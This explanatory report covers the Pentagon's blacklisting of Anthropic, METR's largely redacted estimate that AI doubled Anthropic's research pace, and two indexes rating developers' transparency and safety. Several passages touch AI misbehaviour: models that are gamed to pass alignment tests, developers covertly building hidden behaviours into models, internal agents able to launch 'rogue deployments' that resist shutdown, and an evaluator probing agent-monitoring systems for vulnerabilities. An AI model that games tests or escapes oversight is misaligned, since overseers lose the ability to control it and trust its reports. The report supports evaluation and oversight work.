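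The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do business with the company, even on work unrelated to defence. The formal designation followed in early March under two laws, so Anthropic had to challenge it in two courts.

| | District court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington |
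|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Early decision | Blocked the measures, 26 March | Left the designation in force, 8 April |
| Main ruling | Unlawful, 27 August | Lawful, by two votes to one, 25 September |
| Next step | Observers expected an appeal | Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, 13 October |

Neither ruling overrode the other. In May, when the early decisions already conflicted, Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported that Anthropic could not take on new defence contracts. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

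### Can a developer's influence over its model be a security risk?

The Pentagon's first version of the argument was that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that it could not, and the government did not rebut it. The Pentagon's copies ran on systems that Anthropic could not reach, and Anthropic could not see the prompts, change the model or shut it down. The government then relied on a different argument:

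1. A developer decides how its model behaves before delivering it.
2. The buyer can't find every hidden behaviour by testing, because the model is too large and opaque.
3. So the developer could secretly build its own moral and policy judgements into the model.
4. Anthropic's conduct in the dispute gave the Pentagon reason to distrust it.
5. So relying on Anthropic was a security risk.

*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026), reports that the appeals court's majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Hegseth had stayed within his legal authority, because weighing the dangers of a new technology was part of the secretary's job. A court can reach that conclusion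 without deciding that Anthropic was likely to sabotage anything.

Judge Rita Lin, in California, concluded that the designation was retaliation for criticising the government. The memo behind the designation cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press." Hegseth had threatened to treat Anthropic as essential to national security only days before he labelled it a threat. On 4 March, the day after the designation was signed, a senior Pentagon official emailed Amodei about a possible contract, writing "we are very close here." By April, agencies were discussing how to use Mythos. Anthropic's lawyers argued that a buyer who no longer trusted a supplier could simply stop buying.

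The second and third steps are hard to dismiss. Tests cover only some of the situations in which a model will be used, and Anthropic's undisclosed limits in Fable 5 showed that a developer can deliberately weaken a model on chosen topics. Pentagon officials also worried about having to phone Anthropic during an operation for permission to go beyond its restrictions. That would be a serious dependence even if Anthropic always agreed.

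But those two steps apply to every developer of closed models. The government conceded in the California case that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI. Only the fourth step was specific to Anthropic, and much of the evidence for it was public criticism, which the US Constitution protects. Replacing Claude with OpenAI's model would give the Pentagon a supplier it trusted more, but the Pentagon could not inspect the new model any better than it could inspect Claude. The argument is therefore better support for the general claim that buyers cannot check these models than for banning one company.

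The ban may also discourage openness, because a developer that publicly says its model isn't reliable enough for some military use now risks losing far more than that contract. Thirty-eight people working in AI told the California court that the measures would chill professional debate about the technology's risks.

### What replacing Claude involved

Civilian agencies acted within days. The General Services Administration immediately suspended Claude on a government-wide platform, and the personnel office blocked it the same day. The Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week. At the Department of Health and Human Services, officials were already disabling Claude when they told staff on 2 March to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives."

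The military allowed itself more time, with a memo of 5 March that gave its departments 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from all systems and networks. The memo also extended the ban to contractors. Hegseth had said there were many other vendors, and OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the ban, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). The six-month deadline suggests that switching suppliers was harder than finding one. Each new model on a military system has to pass security tests and separate evaluations before use.

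Contractors had the least clear instructions. Trade associations told the court that their members had ended contracts, frozen partnerships and faced rebuilding products for the government. Some members did not know what to do about work that Claude had already helped to produce. One of Anthropic's partners, whose contract was worth millions of dollars a year, switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Switching was therefore possible, but the court records do not show what it cost or whether the new model did the job as well.

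Anthropic predicted that the full ban would cut its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars, and more than a hundred business customers contacted it with concerns. The California injunction limited the ban's effects, and the company kept growing. Losing even a very large customer did not threaten its survival.

### Losing a supplier and removing one

The Pentagon chose to drop Anthropic as a supplier in their dispute, although many of its contractors had no choice. The Pentagon could set its own deadline and keep Claude running until then. The June order cut off customers who wanted to keep using Fable. They could not set a deadline or keep the model running, because their copy was on computers that Anthropic controlled and the order took effect at once.

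Where a model runs therefore affects how much its users depend on the developer. Anthropic could not have switched off the Pentagon's copies remotely, so a business with a similar arrangement could keep using the model if the developer failed or changed its policy, though it would still have to obey a legal ban. Most customers can get this protection only from an open-weight model.

Anthropic could challenge the Pentagon's designation in court, and one judge ordered the government to produce its evidence. Anthropic's customers had much less recourse. Contractors' associations could file supporting briefs, but foreign users of Fable had no published order to contest and no procedure for requesting an exemption. Marciniak counts this lack of review among the signs of dangerous dependence. However, most of these users could do their work with another model.

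## What outside evaluators saw at Anthropic and could publish

In August 2026 the nonprofit evaluator METR began investigating how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic gave it access to internal data and staff. On 5 November METR reported that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI was probably the main reason. But Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so nobody else can check the conclusion.

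Faster research could widen a developer's lead over its rivals and would leave outsiders less time to test each model before the next one is released.

### Eleven weeks of access

METR's team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff and worked from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That is about half a year's work for one person. The team interviewed around 15 Anthropic employees. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens, the units in which developers charge for model use, and METR used most of them to analyse data. METR could afford to work without a fee, having announced in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months.

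*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR calling its access to Anthropic unprecedented. Anthropic showed METR measurements from the main stages of training, the computing power used in each stage, benchmark scores for unreleased models, forecasts for a future model, and analyses of how much AI sped up the work. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR also reviewed staffing data and employee surveys.

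METR alone controlled its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could decline individual requests for information. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR worked from records and interviews, and neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models. METR had to take Anthropic's scores for those models as given, so a mistake in the company's testing could have carried over into METR's estimate.

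Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. It did so partway through, before METR had reached any conclusion. Anthropic has published its own figures on the allocation of computing power, which METR has not confirmed, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The paper proposes that the public follow this allocation, how much of AI research AI performs, and how well people oversee AI agents.

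### How much faster

METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one scale. METR compared the index's growth rate since October 2025 with its growth rate between March 2024 and October 2025. A ratio of 2 means Anthropic made as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at the earlier rate.

| Estimate | Pace relative to the earlier period |
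|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, with 1.3 or 3 not surprising |
| Anthropic's index | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The index under other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With all developers' models included | 1.4 |

At the low end, the choice of method matters more than statistical noise, since some reasonable choices give almost no acceleration. METR suggested that the drop to 1.4 may have occurred because Anthropic's earlier figures were understated or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

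Access to unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic system card, to about 1.9. The internal models also make it hard to argue that there was a single jump with the Mythos model and no lasting change of pace, which Mowshowitz pointed out someone could argue from the public models alone.

METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, also arrived at 1.7, which they calculated was five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress.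 They now expect AI to be able to replace human AI researchers in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

A benchmark index is limited evidence for such large conclusions. METR measured progress on well-specified tasks and was unsure how that progress related to broader abilities. Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated, meaning models already score close to the maximum. METR reported that AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, although researchers described "signs of life".

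### From one number to a tenfold speed-up

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked out how much faster Anthropic's researchers would have to be for METR's estimate to be right. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and had not seen the unredacted version. The calculation has three steps:

1. Models improve because developers use more computing power and find better algorithms. If computing power grows no faster than before, algorithms have to supply the whole acceleration. For overall progress to double, algorithms would have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast.
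2. Finding better algorithms takes labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the speed-up in labour has to be the square of the speed-up in algorithms. Cotra allowed for uncertainty by using 2 to 3 times for algorithms, which gives 4 to 9 times for labour.
3. Faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so keeping up the pace takes still more labour. Cotra's final guess was about 10 times.

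Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about 12 times, which is close to Cotra's figure. But people are poor judges of how much a tool helps them, and the calculation depends heavily on its starting point. If overall progress were only 1.4 times as fast, the same assumptions would give 1.6 to 1.8 in the first step and roughly 3 in the second. A threefold speed-up of researchers would be impressive, but much less alarming than a tenfold one. A reader needs the other evidence METR saw to choose between the two starting points.

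### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had the right to disclose any redactions and whether its findings depended significantly on the redacted material, and it used that right at the top of the page. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers."

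METR's report includes a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Set beside the published findings, the main gaps were these:

| Subject | Published | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| Pace of progress | Growth in the benchmark index | Key intermediate measures and estimates of progress in algorithms |
| AI's contribution | A guess of about 80% | The reasons for the guess |
| The next year | No obvious bottleneck | Details of possible bottlenecks, and forecasts for future models |

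METR found it hard even to describe some of the missing evidence without revealing it. It acknowledged that the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than is ideal.

Readers have to trust METR's interpretation of the missing evidence as well as its accuracy in reporting it. METR wrote that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure what to make of it. According to Brinsa, most of the METR staff on the project, though apparently not all, judged that progress was about twice as fast. Another team with the same records might have concluded that it was 1.5 times as fast.

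Mowshowitz thought METR was implying that its unpublished evidence was stronger than what it could publish. That may well be true, since METR called the unpublished evidence more informative, but nobody outside METR and Anthropic can check.

### The case for secrecy

Publishing the evidence could have worsened the problem METR was studying. If rapid AI-driven progress is dangerous, a public account of how Anthropic achieved it would help other developers go faster too, including any with weaker safeguards. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic argued more generally that some information about its safety work could help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive.

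Redaction rights also make access possible, because a developer that expected its training methods to be published would probably show an evaluator much less. Mowshowitz wanted fewer redactions but accepted them if the alternative was no report.

The same information can be withheld for commercial or safety reasons, so outsiders can't easily tell which reason applies. Rivals would learn from Anthropic's estimates of progress in algorithms, so the company has a reason to withhold them whether or not it cares about safety. Outsiders had the same difficulty with the hidden limits in Claude Fable 5.

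Outsiders can check secret evidence without giving it to rivals. A second evaluator could read the full record and report whether it agreed with METR. The journalist Kelsey Piper suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and Mowshowitz endorsed the idea and thought legislators should see the full report. Anthropic could also publish the evidence later, when competitors would gain less from it, although a warning about fast progress also becomes less useful with time.

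### Two versions of the August risk report

Anthropic published its risk report on 14 August 2026, covering the period up to 15 July. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the report disclosed an eleven-month gap in those filters. Anthropic also raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, credited the company with revealing much that it did not have to, provided it had not left out the worst.

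Anthropic was less informative about the speed of its research. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that went into Anthropic's products and systems. In the public version of its report, Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." METR also read a private version. Brinsa compared the two and found that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

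METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Readers of the public version could not tell whether Anthropic meant 1.3 or 1.97, and the difference mattered because two is the multiple in the company's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The public wording did accurately describe the central estimate, and Anthropic had a reason not to round up if it believed the estimate was too high.

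METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from the models it had as of 15 July were low. It also found it plausible that Anthropic had crossed its early warning threshold by then, since that threshold is meant to be reached before the risk is high. Cotra, writing the day after METR published, concluded from METR's findings and Anthropic's own definition that the company had crossed the threshold. Four days later, Anthropic announced in its amended prospectus that it had met the threshold, basing this on what it expected from future models.

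METR's correction came twelve weeks after the risk report. At twice its old pace, Anthropic would have made as much progress in that time as it used to make in more than five months. A review that would once have been reasonably quick can now arrive after the models it discusses are out of date.

### A conclusion without adequate evidence

METR had been more critical of Anthropic's previous risk report, from February 2026. In it, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development. In a review published on 8 May, METR agreed with that conclusion but judged the report's evidence inadequate. If it had relied on the report alone, it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion.

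The report drew on a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model. METR objected that the sample was too small, the questions too coarse and the framing unhelpful, and that earlier research had shown that well-calibrated answers to such surveys are hard to get. Anthropic had also miscounted a missing response as a "no". METR was persuaded mainly by other evidence. Its own tests suggested that the model could not do research and development in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated any of them.

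One of METR's criticisms was that the report overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating it completely. Six months later, METR concluded that this was probably happening at Anthropic.

The February report also shows that a lack of redactions doesn't prove openness, because a developer can leave evidence out of a report entirely. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic had not asked METR to comment on any specific redactions. Yet the February report relied heavily on internal tests, monitoring and survey responses that the public could not see. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave this evidence out, so readers had neither the evidence nor an outside opinion on its omission.

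### When redactions mattered little

METR could publish its evidence more easily in a study of four developers: Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents plausibly could start small rogue deployments, but could not make them highly robust against attempts to stop them. Except where METR stated otherwise in the report, no redacted information was important to these conclusions.

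The difference in subject probably explains much of the contrast with the November assessment. To judge whether an agent might escape control, METR could itself test the companies' most capable internal models and read their raw chains of thought, the text the models produce while reasoning. It could then describe an agent's behaviour without revealing how the developer had trained it. Evidence about the pace of research consists largely of facts about training, which are a developer's most valuable secrets. Outside evaluators can therefore disclose much more about a model's behaviour than about how soon the developer will produce its successors.

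The four companies had no right to approve the final report, and METR considered this an improvement on some earlier arrangements. But until a company approved the release of its information, it could have left the study without public notice. If a company had withdrawn because it disliked what METR was finding, readers would not have known that it had taken part.

METR acknowledged that its need for good relations with the companies affected the work. It offered the silent exit partly for that reason, and it set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main conclusions, as any careful writer might. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, so its report gives little help to readers who want to know which of the four developers is safest.

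### OpenAI's assessors and its dismissed researchers

In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors (METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire) in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the assessor to delay publication.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that Anthropic gave six METR staff employee-like access in October, including company equipment and workspace. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. How narrow they are in practice will need watching, because in the acceleration assessment, which was already under way, Anthropic could redact any non-public information and removed most of the best evidence. Its other evaluators, including the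 biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, have less access and more limited rights to publish.

OpenAI's choice of four organisations will spread the public's trust more widely only if their scopes overlap. If one assessor examines monitoring and another examines what happens inside the model, readers get only one opinion on each.

A month earlier, on 9 October, OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. The company called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the researchers broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

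The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared what the company said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

OpenAI may have had a legitimate complaint. A company that lets an evaluator in needs rules about what its staff can share, and someone can break those rules while doing useful safety work. Judging the dismissals would require seeing the messages and the investigation's findings. Whether or not they were justified, the dismissals could make evaluators' work harder. METR relied on interviews at Anthropic to interpret the numbers, and employees at any developer will say less if they fear being fired for telling an evaluator too much. A list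 of redactions would not show what they withheld, because the evaluator would never have had the information.

### What access achieves

In March, METR reported that one of its employees had spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring AI agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. In October, it reported similar results from three weeks at OpenAI, where a METR employee worked with one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws that affected its live systems, but METR has not verified this. Such findings are useful even if the public never learns the technical details, because the developer can fix the flaws.

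A judgement about risk is harder to use without the evidence behind it. Investors can rely on a financial auditor's short opinion partly because accountants have agreed rules on how to count revenue and debt. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argued that research on losing control of AI has no such settled methods. Developers do not make standardised claims that an auditor could confirm or reject, and models may have learned to do well on alignment tests without being aligned. Cotra therefore argued that the field cannot develop safety standards by relying on opaque judgement. Irene Solaiman, who leads policy at Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that repeatable tests matter alongside access.

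Anthropic has compared its embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks, but a bank cannot choose or dismiss its examiners, whereas Anthropic invited METR and could stop cooperating with it. METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. It also disclosed that a member of the assessment team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work, but in a field this small many evaluators will be possible recruits for the companies they evaluate.

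Anthropic's standard for independence is that evaluators should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. METR's outside funding helps it meet the financial part. The operational part is harder to meet, because evaluators need a developer's permission to study its internal research unless the law requires the developer to give them access.

Even when outside evaluators have access, the public still depends on a few organisations. METR now has staff or agreements at both Anthropic and OpenAI, and has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. If its methods miss something, the same error could affect what people believe about both companies. Still, METR has shown that it will contradict a company that gives it access. Its November review gave the public a reason to read "not yet by a factor of 2" in the August report as meaning almost two.

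## How two indexes score developers' transparency and safety practices

METR studied a few developers closely. Two indexes compare more developers, mostly using what the companies publish or agree to tell researchers, and no frontier developer did well on either. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT, scores how much companies disclose about their main models. The AI Safety Index, from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, grades how responsibly companies develop and release their models.

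The results also bear on an economic argument that competition should force developers to disclose, because customers will assume the worst about a company that discloses nothing.

### One hundred indicators

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators worth one point each. Of these indicators, 34 cover what went into the model, such as data, labour and computing power. Thirty cover the model itself, including its abilities and risks, and 36 cover how people use it and how the company responds to problems.

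The researchers contacted 23 companies, and seven agreed to write a report answering every indicator: AI21 Labs, Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, OpenAI and Writer. The team wrote reports on six others from public documents, because leaving out companies like Anthropic and DeepSeek would have made the index much less useful. An AI agent built on Claude helped with the search and found material the team had missed on an average of 13 indicators per company, though people had to remove irrelevant results.

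Two researchers scored each indicator independently and agreed 89% of the time. The companies could then submit corrections, which raised their scores by almost ten points on average.

Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points, and the others averaged 25. Part of the gap is because companies used the reports to release information that outsiders couldn't have found. Anthropic commented on the team's draft but didn't write a report, so its score may understate what it would have been willing to disclose.

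A company earns a point for disclosing information about a practice, whether or not the practice is good. It can also earn a point by explaining that it lacks the information and naming who has it, such as a cloud provider that knows how much energy the training used.

### Lower scores on a harder test

The average score was 40.7, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history. Writer came second with 72, and AI21 Labs third with 66. Midjourney, which makes image models, and xAI, the developer of Grok, tied for last with 14 each. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, and Mistral's from 55 to 18.

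Disclosure declined less than the drop in the average suggests. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same, 55 were new, and the researchers made some of the rest stricter. For example, a company could earn a point in 2024 for a vague description of what its model could do, but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained the model to have.

The list of companies also changed. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Midjourney and xAI were new, and none scored above 32. The nine companies in both editions lost only five or six points on average, because large gains by IBM and Writer offset much of the other companies' losses.

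Some companies did disclose less, regardless of the scoring rules. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its source of computing power in 2024 but not in 2025. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the size of its training data, even though it ranked third. Meta published no technical report for Llama 4. Google published one for Gemini 2.5, but so late that British lawmakers questioned whether it was keeping its public commitments, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025).

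Companies also cooperated less. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% a year earlier. The December 2025 edition appears to be the latest, but it scored models that their developers have since replaced, such as Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3.

### What companies disclose least

Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, how people use the models and the effects of that use. They earned an average of 15% of the available points for disclosing basic properties of their data, such as its size and languages, and eight of the 13 earned none. Only IBM gave enough detail for outsiders to recreate its training data.

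Companies earned 26% of the points for computing power. Nine of the 13 named their supplier, the only fact about computing power that more than half of them disclosed. Only IBM and Writer disclosed how much computing their final training run took. Ten companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, gave none of the key figures on environmental impact. No company published detailed figures on how much people used its main model.

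Some of the missing information would be useful to customers. All 13 companies published a list of changes to their model, but six, including Amazon, Meta and xAI, didn't explain how they number and retire versions. Without that explanation, customers may struggle to tell whether they are still using the version they tested.

### Why companies that sell to businesses score higher

The four companies that sell mainly to businesses averaged 68 points, compared with 30 for the seven that serve both businesses and consumers and 22.5 for the two consumer companies, Meta and Midjourney. Wan and colleagues suggested that business customers ask for more information because they take on some of a model's risks when they build it into a product. A bank might want to know whether a model's training data could lead to a lawsuit, while someone planning a holiday with ChatGPT has little use for this information.

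Another explanation is that the top three had less to lose from disclosure. IBM put the cost of its Granite model at about $10 million, and Writer estimated $7–8 million for its own. Leading models cost hundreds of millions, so a frontier developer's training methods are worth far more to a rival. Amazon's low score of 39 supports this explanation, because Amazon also sells mainly to businesses but is one of the largest companies in the industry. The sample has only four business sellers, too few to show how much each explanation contributes.

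### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. The institute collected public documents, news reports and benchmark results, and sent each company a survey of 35 questions. Seven outside reviewers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, then graded the companies in the areas the reviewers knew best, choosing how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades within each area, then averaged the six areas.

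Anthropic came first with a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind received a C, Meta a D+, and the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D-. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The text of the report gives OpenAI a C+, but OpenAI's score of 2.28 is just below the 2.3 required for that grade.

Developers scored worst on their plans to control future AI that could match or exceed human abilities, and none scored above a D+. Reviewers also criticised the leading developers for weakening their pledges to pause.

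Grades for sharing information were higher. Anthropic received a B+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a B-, Meta a D+, and the other five a D or D-. Anthropic was the only company to publish both its system prompts (the standing instructions it gives a model) and a specification of how the model should behave. OpenAI published a specification, xAI some of its prompts, and the rest neither.

Anthropic's B+ is already out of date because it doesn't cover Claude Fable 5, which the company released six days after evidence collection ended. The model had limits that Anthropic hid from users but described in the system card. Reviewers might have marked the company down for hiding them or given it credit for disclosing them.

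The grades are expert judgements, and the institute keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, so readers can't see how much the reviewers disagreed. Small differences, such as Z.ai's 0.88 against Alibaba's 0.87, aren't meaningful. The institute acknowledged that it had to assume companies' official reports were truthful, and that it had difficulty distinguishing a company with poor practices from one that discloses little about good ones.

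The institute also campaigns on the subject it grades. In October 2025 it organised a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. The ten indicators for information sharing include whether a company has endorsed that statement, whether it answered the institute's survey, and how it engages with proposed safety laws. The column's label is therefore misleading, because a company that disclosed everything but opposed regulation could lose marks for information sharing. The grades still have some use, since the institute publishes the evidence it gave the reviewers.

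### Companies in both indexes

| Company | Transparency score, 2025 | Overall safety grade, 2026 | Information sharing, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46 | C+ | B+ |
| Google | 41 | C | B- |
| OpenAI | 35 | C | B- |
| DeepSeek | 32 | F | D- |
| Meta | 31 | D+ | D+ |
| Alibaba | 26 | D- | D |
| Mistral | 18 | F | D- |
| xAI | 14 | F | D |

The same three companies lead both lists, and the rank correlation between the transparency scores and the overall safety scores is 0.79, where 1 would mean an identical order. But the indexes measure different things, as DeepSeek's results show most clearly. DeepSeek earned 75% of the transparency index's points for basic information about the model and 44% for computing power, the third-best result in that category. It disclosed nothing about who uses its models or how it monitors them after release. The Future of Life Institute asks little about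 a model's design and a lot about safety policies, and DeepSeek has published no safety framework.

OpenAI's results are almost the reverse. It earned no points for information about the model or its computing power, but 60% for risks and 80% for safeguards. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google tied for the safety reviewers' best grade in risk assessment. Anthropic disclosed nearly everything OpenAI did and more. It could get a B+ for information sharing despite a transparency score of 46 because the institute did not ask about the size of its training data or its energy use.

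The two sets of evidence are also about a year apart, so some differences may reflect changes at the companies. Meta's transparency score halved in 2025, but its safety grade rose from a D to a D+ by summer 2026.

The safety index concentrates on companies with the most capable models and doesn't include IBM. IBM's score of 95 on the transparency index shows that a company can disclose almost everything on that index's list and stay in business, but not that IBM's models are safer than Anthropic's.

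### Why competition might force disclosure

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom explained in separate 1981 papers how a market could make sellers reveal their quality without any law requiring it, a process known as unraveling.

Suppose five firms sell models of quality 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10. Each firm knows its own quality. Buyers know the five numbers but not which firm has which, and they pay according to the quality they expect. A firm can reveal its quality at no cost, but it can't lie. If all five keep quiet, buyers expect the average, 50, from each.

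| Firms still silent | Quality buyers expect from them | Firms that gain by disclosing |
|---|---|---|
| 90, 70, 50, 30, 10 | 50 | 90 and 70 |
| 50, 30, 10 | 30 | 50 |
| 30, 10 | 20 | 30 |
| 10 | 10 | None |

The two best firms disclose first because buyers are undervaluing them. Once they disclose, the average quality of the firms still silent falls, which gives the next-best firm a reason to disclose. This continues until only the worst firm is silent, and buyers can then infer exactly what it is selling.

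If AI developers with good safety test results published them to win customers, and customers treated the absence of a test as a bad result, nobody would need to order developers to publish their tests.

### Which conditions fail

**Claims are hard to verify.** If the firm with a quality of 10 could claim 90 without anyone finding out, buyers would ignore every claim and go back to expecting 50. Twelve of the 13 companies in the transparency index published tests of their models' abilities, but only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts needed to repeat them. None adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test questions. A model trained on the questions can score well without being very capable. The threat of a lawsuit makes some claims more credible, as it did in Anthropic's prospectus, but most safety documents don't carry that liability.

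**Disclosure helps rivals.** Suppose disclosing hurts each firm as much as losing 25 points of quality. The best firm still discloses, since 90 − 25 = 65 is more than the average of 50 for all firms. The average of the silent group falls to 40, so the second firm also discloses and gets 45. The remaining three average 30, so the firm with a quality of 50 stays silent, because it would get only 25 by disclosing. Buyers then can't distinguish it from the worst firm.

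Developers say disclosure can harm them. Anthropic's entry gave the same explanation for 27 indicators, that the information was proprietary and the company was protecting its competitive position and intellectual property. Google argued that publishing the amount of computing used in training, together with other details, could reveal its methods to competitors and help attackers reverse-engineer the model. Disclosing training data can also invite copyright claims, and Anthropic settled one copyright case for $1.5 billion. Because developers have ordinary commercial reasons to withhold information, a customer can't conclude that a silent developer has something bad to hide.

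Some of these drawbacks may be exaggerated. In *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, Ritchie (2026) proposed that developers start by publishing how much computing power they used to train each model, which they already know and could release immediately. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic earned any points for computing power in the 2025 index, although OpenAI's Sam Altman has said the company wants to "be extremely transparent" and Anthropic's Dario Amodei has written that "the public deserves to know what is going on".

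**There is no agreed measure.** Everyone in the example agrees that 90 is better than 70, but a real developer can choose whichever measure makes it look good. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, scored the documentation of 39 individual models on 21 questions drawn from the EU's AI Act. Open-weight models from Meta and OpenAI tied for third place, although Meta came ninth and OpenAI seventh of 13 companies in the transparency index, which scored each company on its flagship model.

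Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that the standardised data needed to track progress on fairness, privacy and explainability does not exist. Buyers may also want different kinds of information. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (2026) asked people to imagine choosing a model for a chatbot and to rank features such as cited sources, warnings about unsuitable uses and public information about training data. A developer can provide one of these without providing another, so the absence of one is only weak evidence about the developer's overall quality.

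Many buyers do not look at disclosures, and a firm gains from disclosing only among those who do. If two in five buyers pay attention, the best firm gains 40 points of expected quality among them, or 16 points averaged over all buyers. That is less than the disclosure cost of 25, so it stays silent, and so does every other firm. Unraveling would still happen if disclosure were free, but when many buyers are inattentive, even a modest cost is enough to prevent it.

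Few people compare two developers' safety documents before opening a chatbot. Zhu found that developers don't announce most changes that weaken their safety commitments, so even careful readers can miss them.

### Do the results fit?

Complete unraveling clearly hasn't happened. Scores in the transparency index range from 14 to 95, and most companies rated in both 2024 and 2025 scored lower in 2025. If customers punished silence, as the theory of unraveling requires, the lowest-scoring companies would have had a strong reason to catch up. Harder indicators may explain some of the lower scores, but not why fewer companies agreed to take part.

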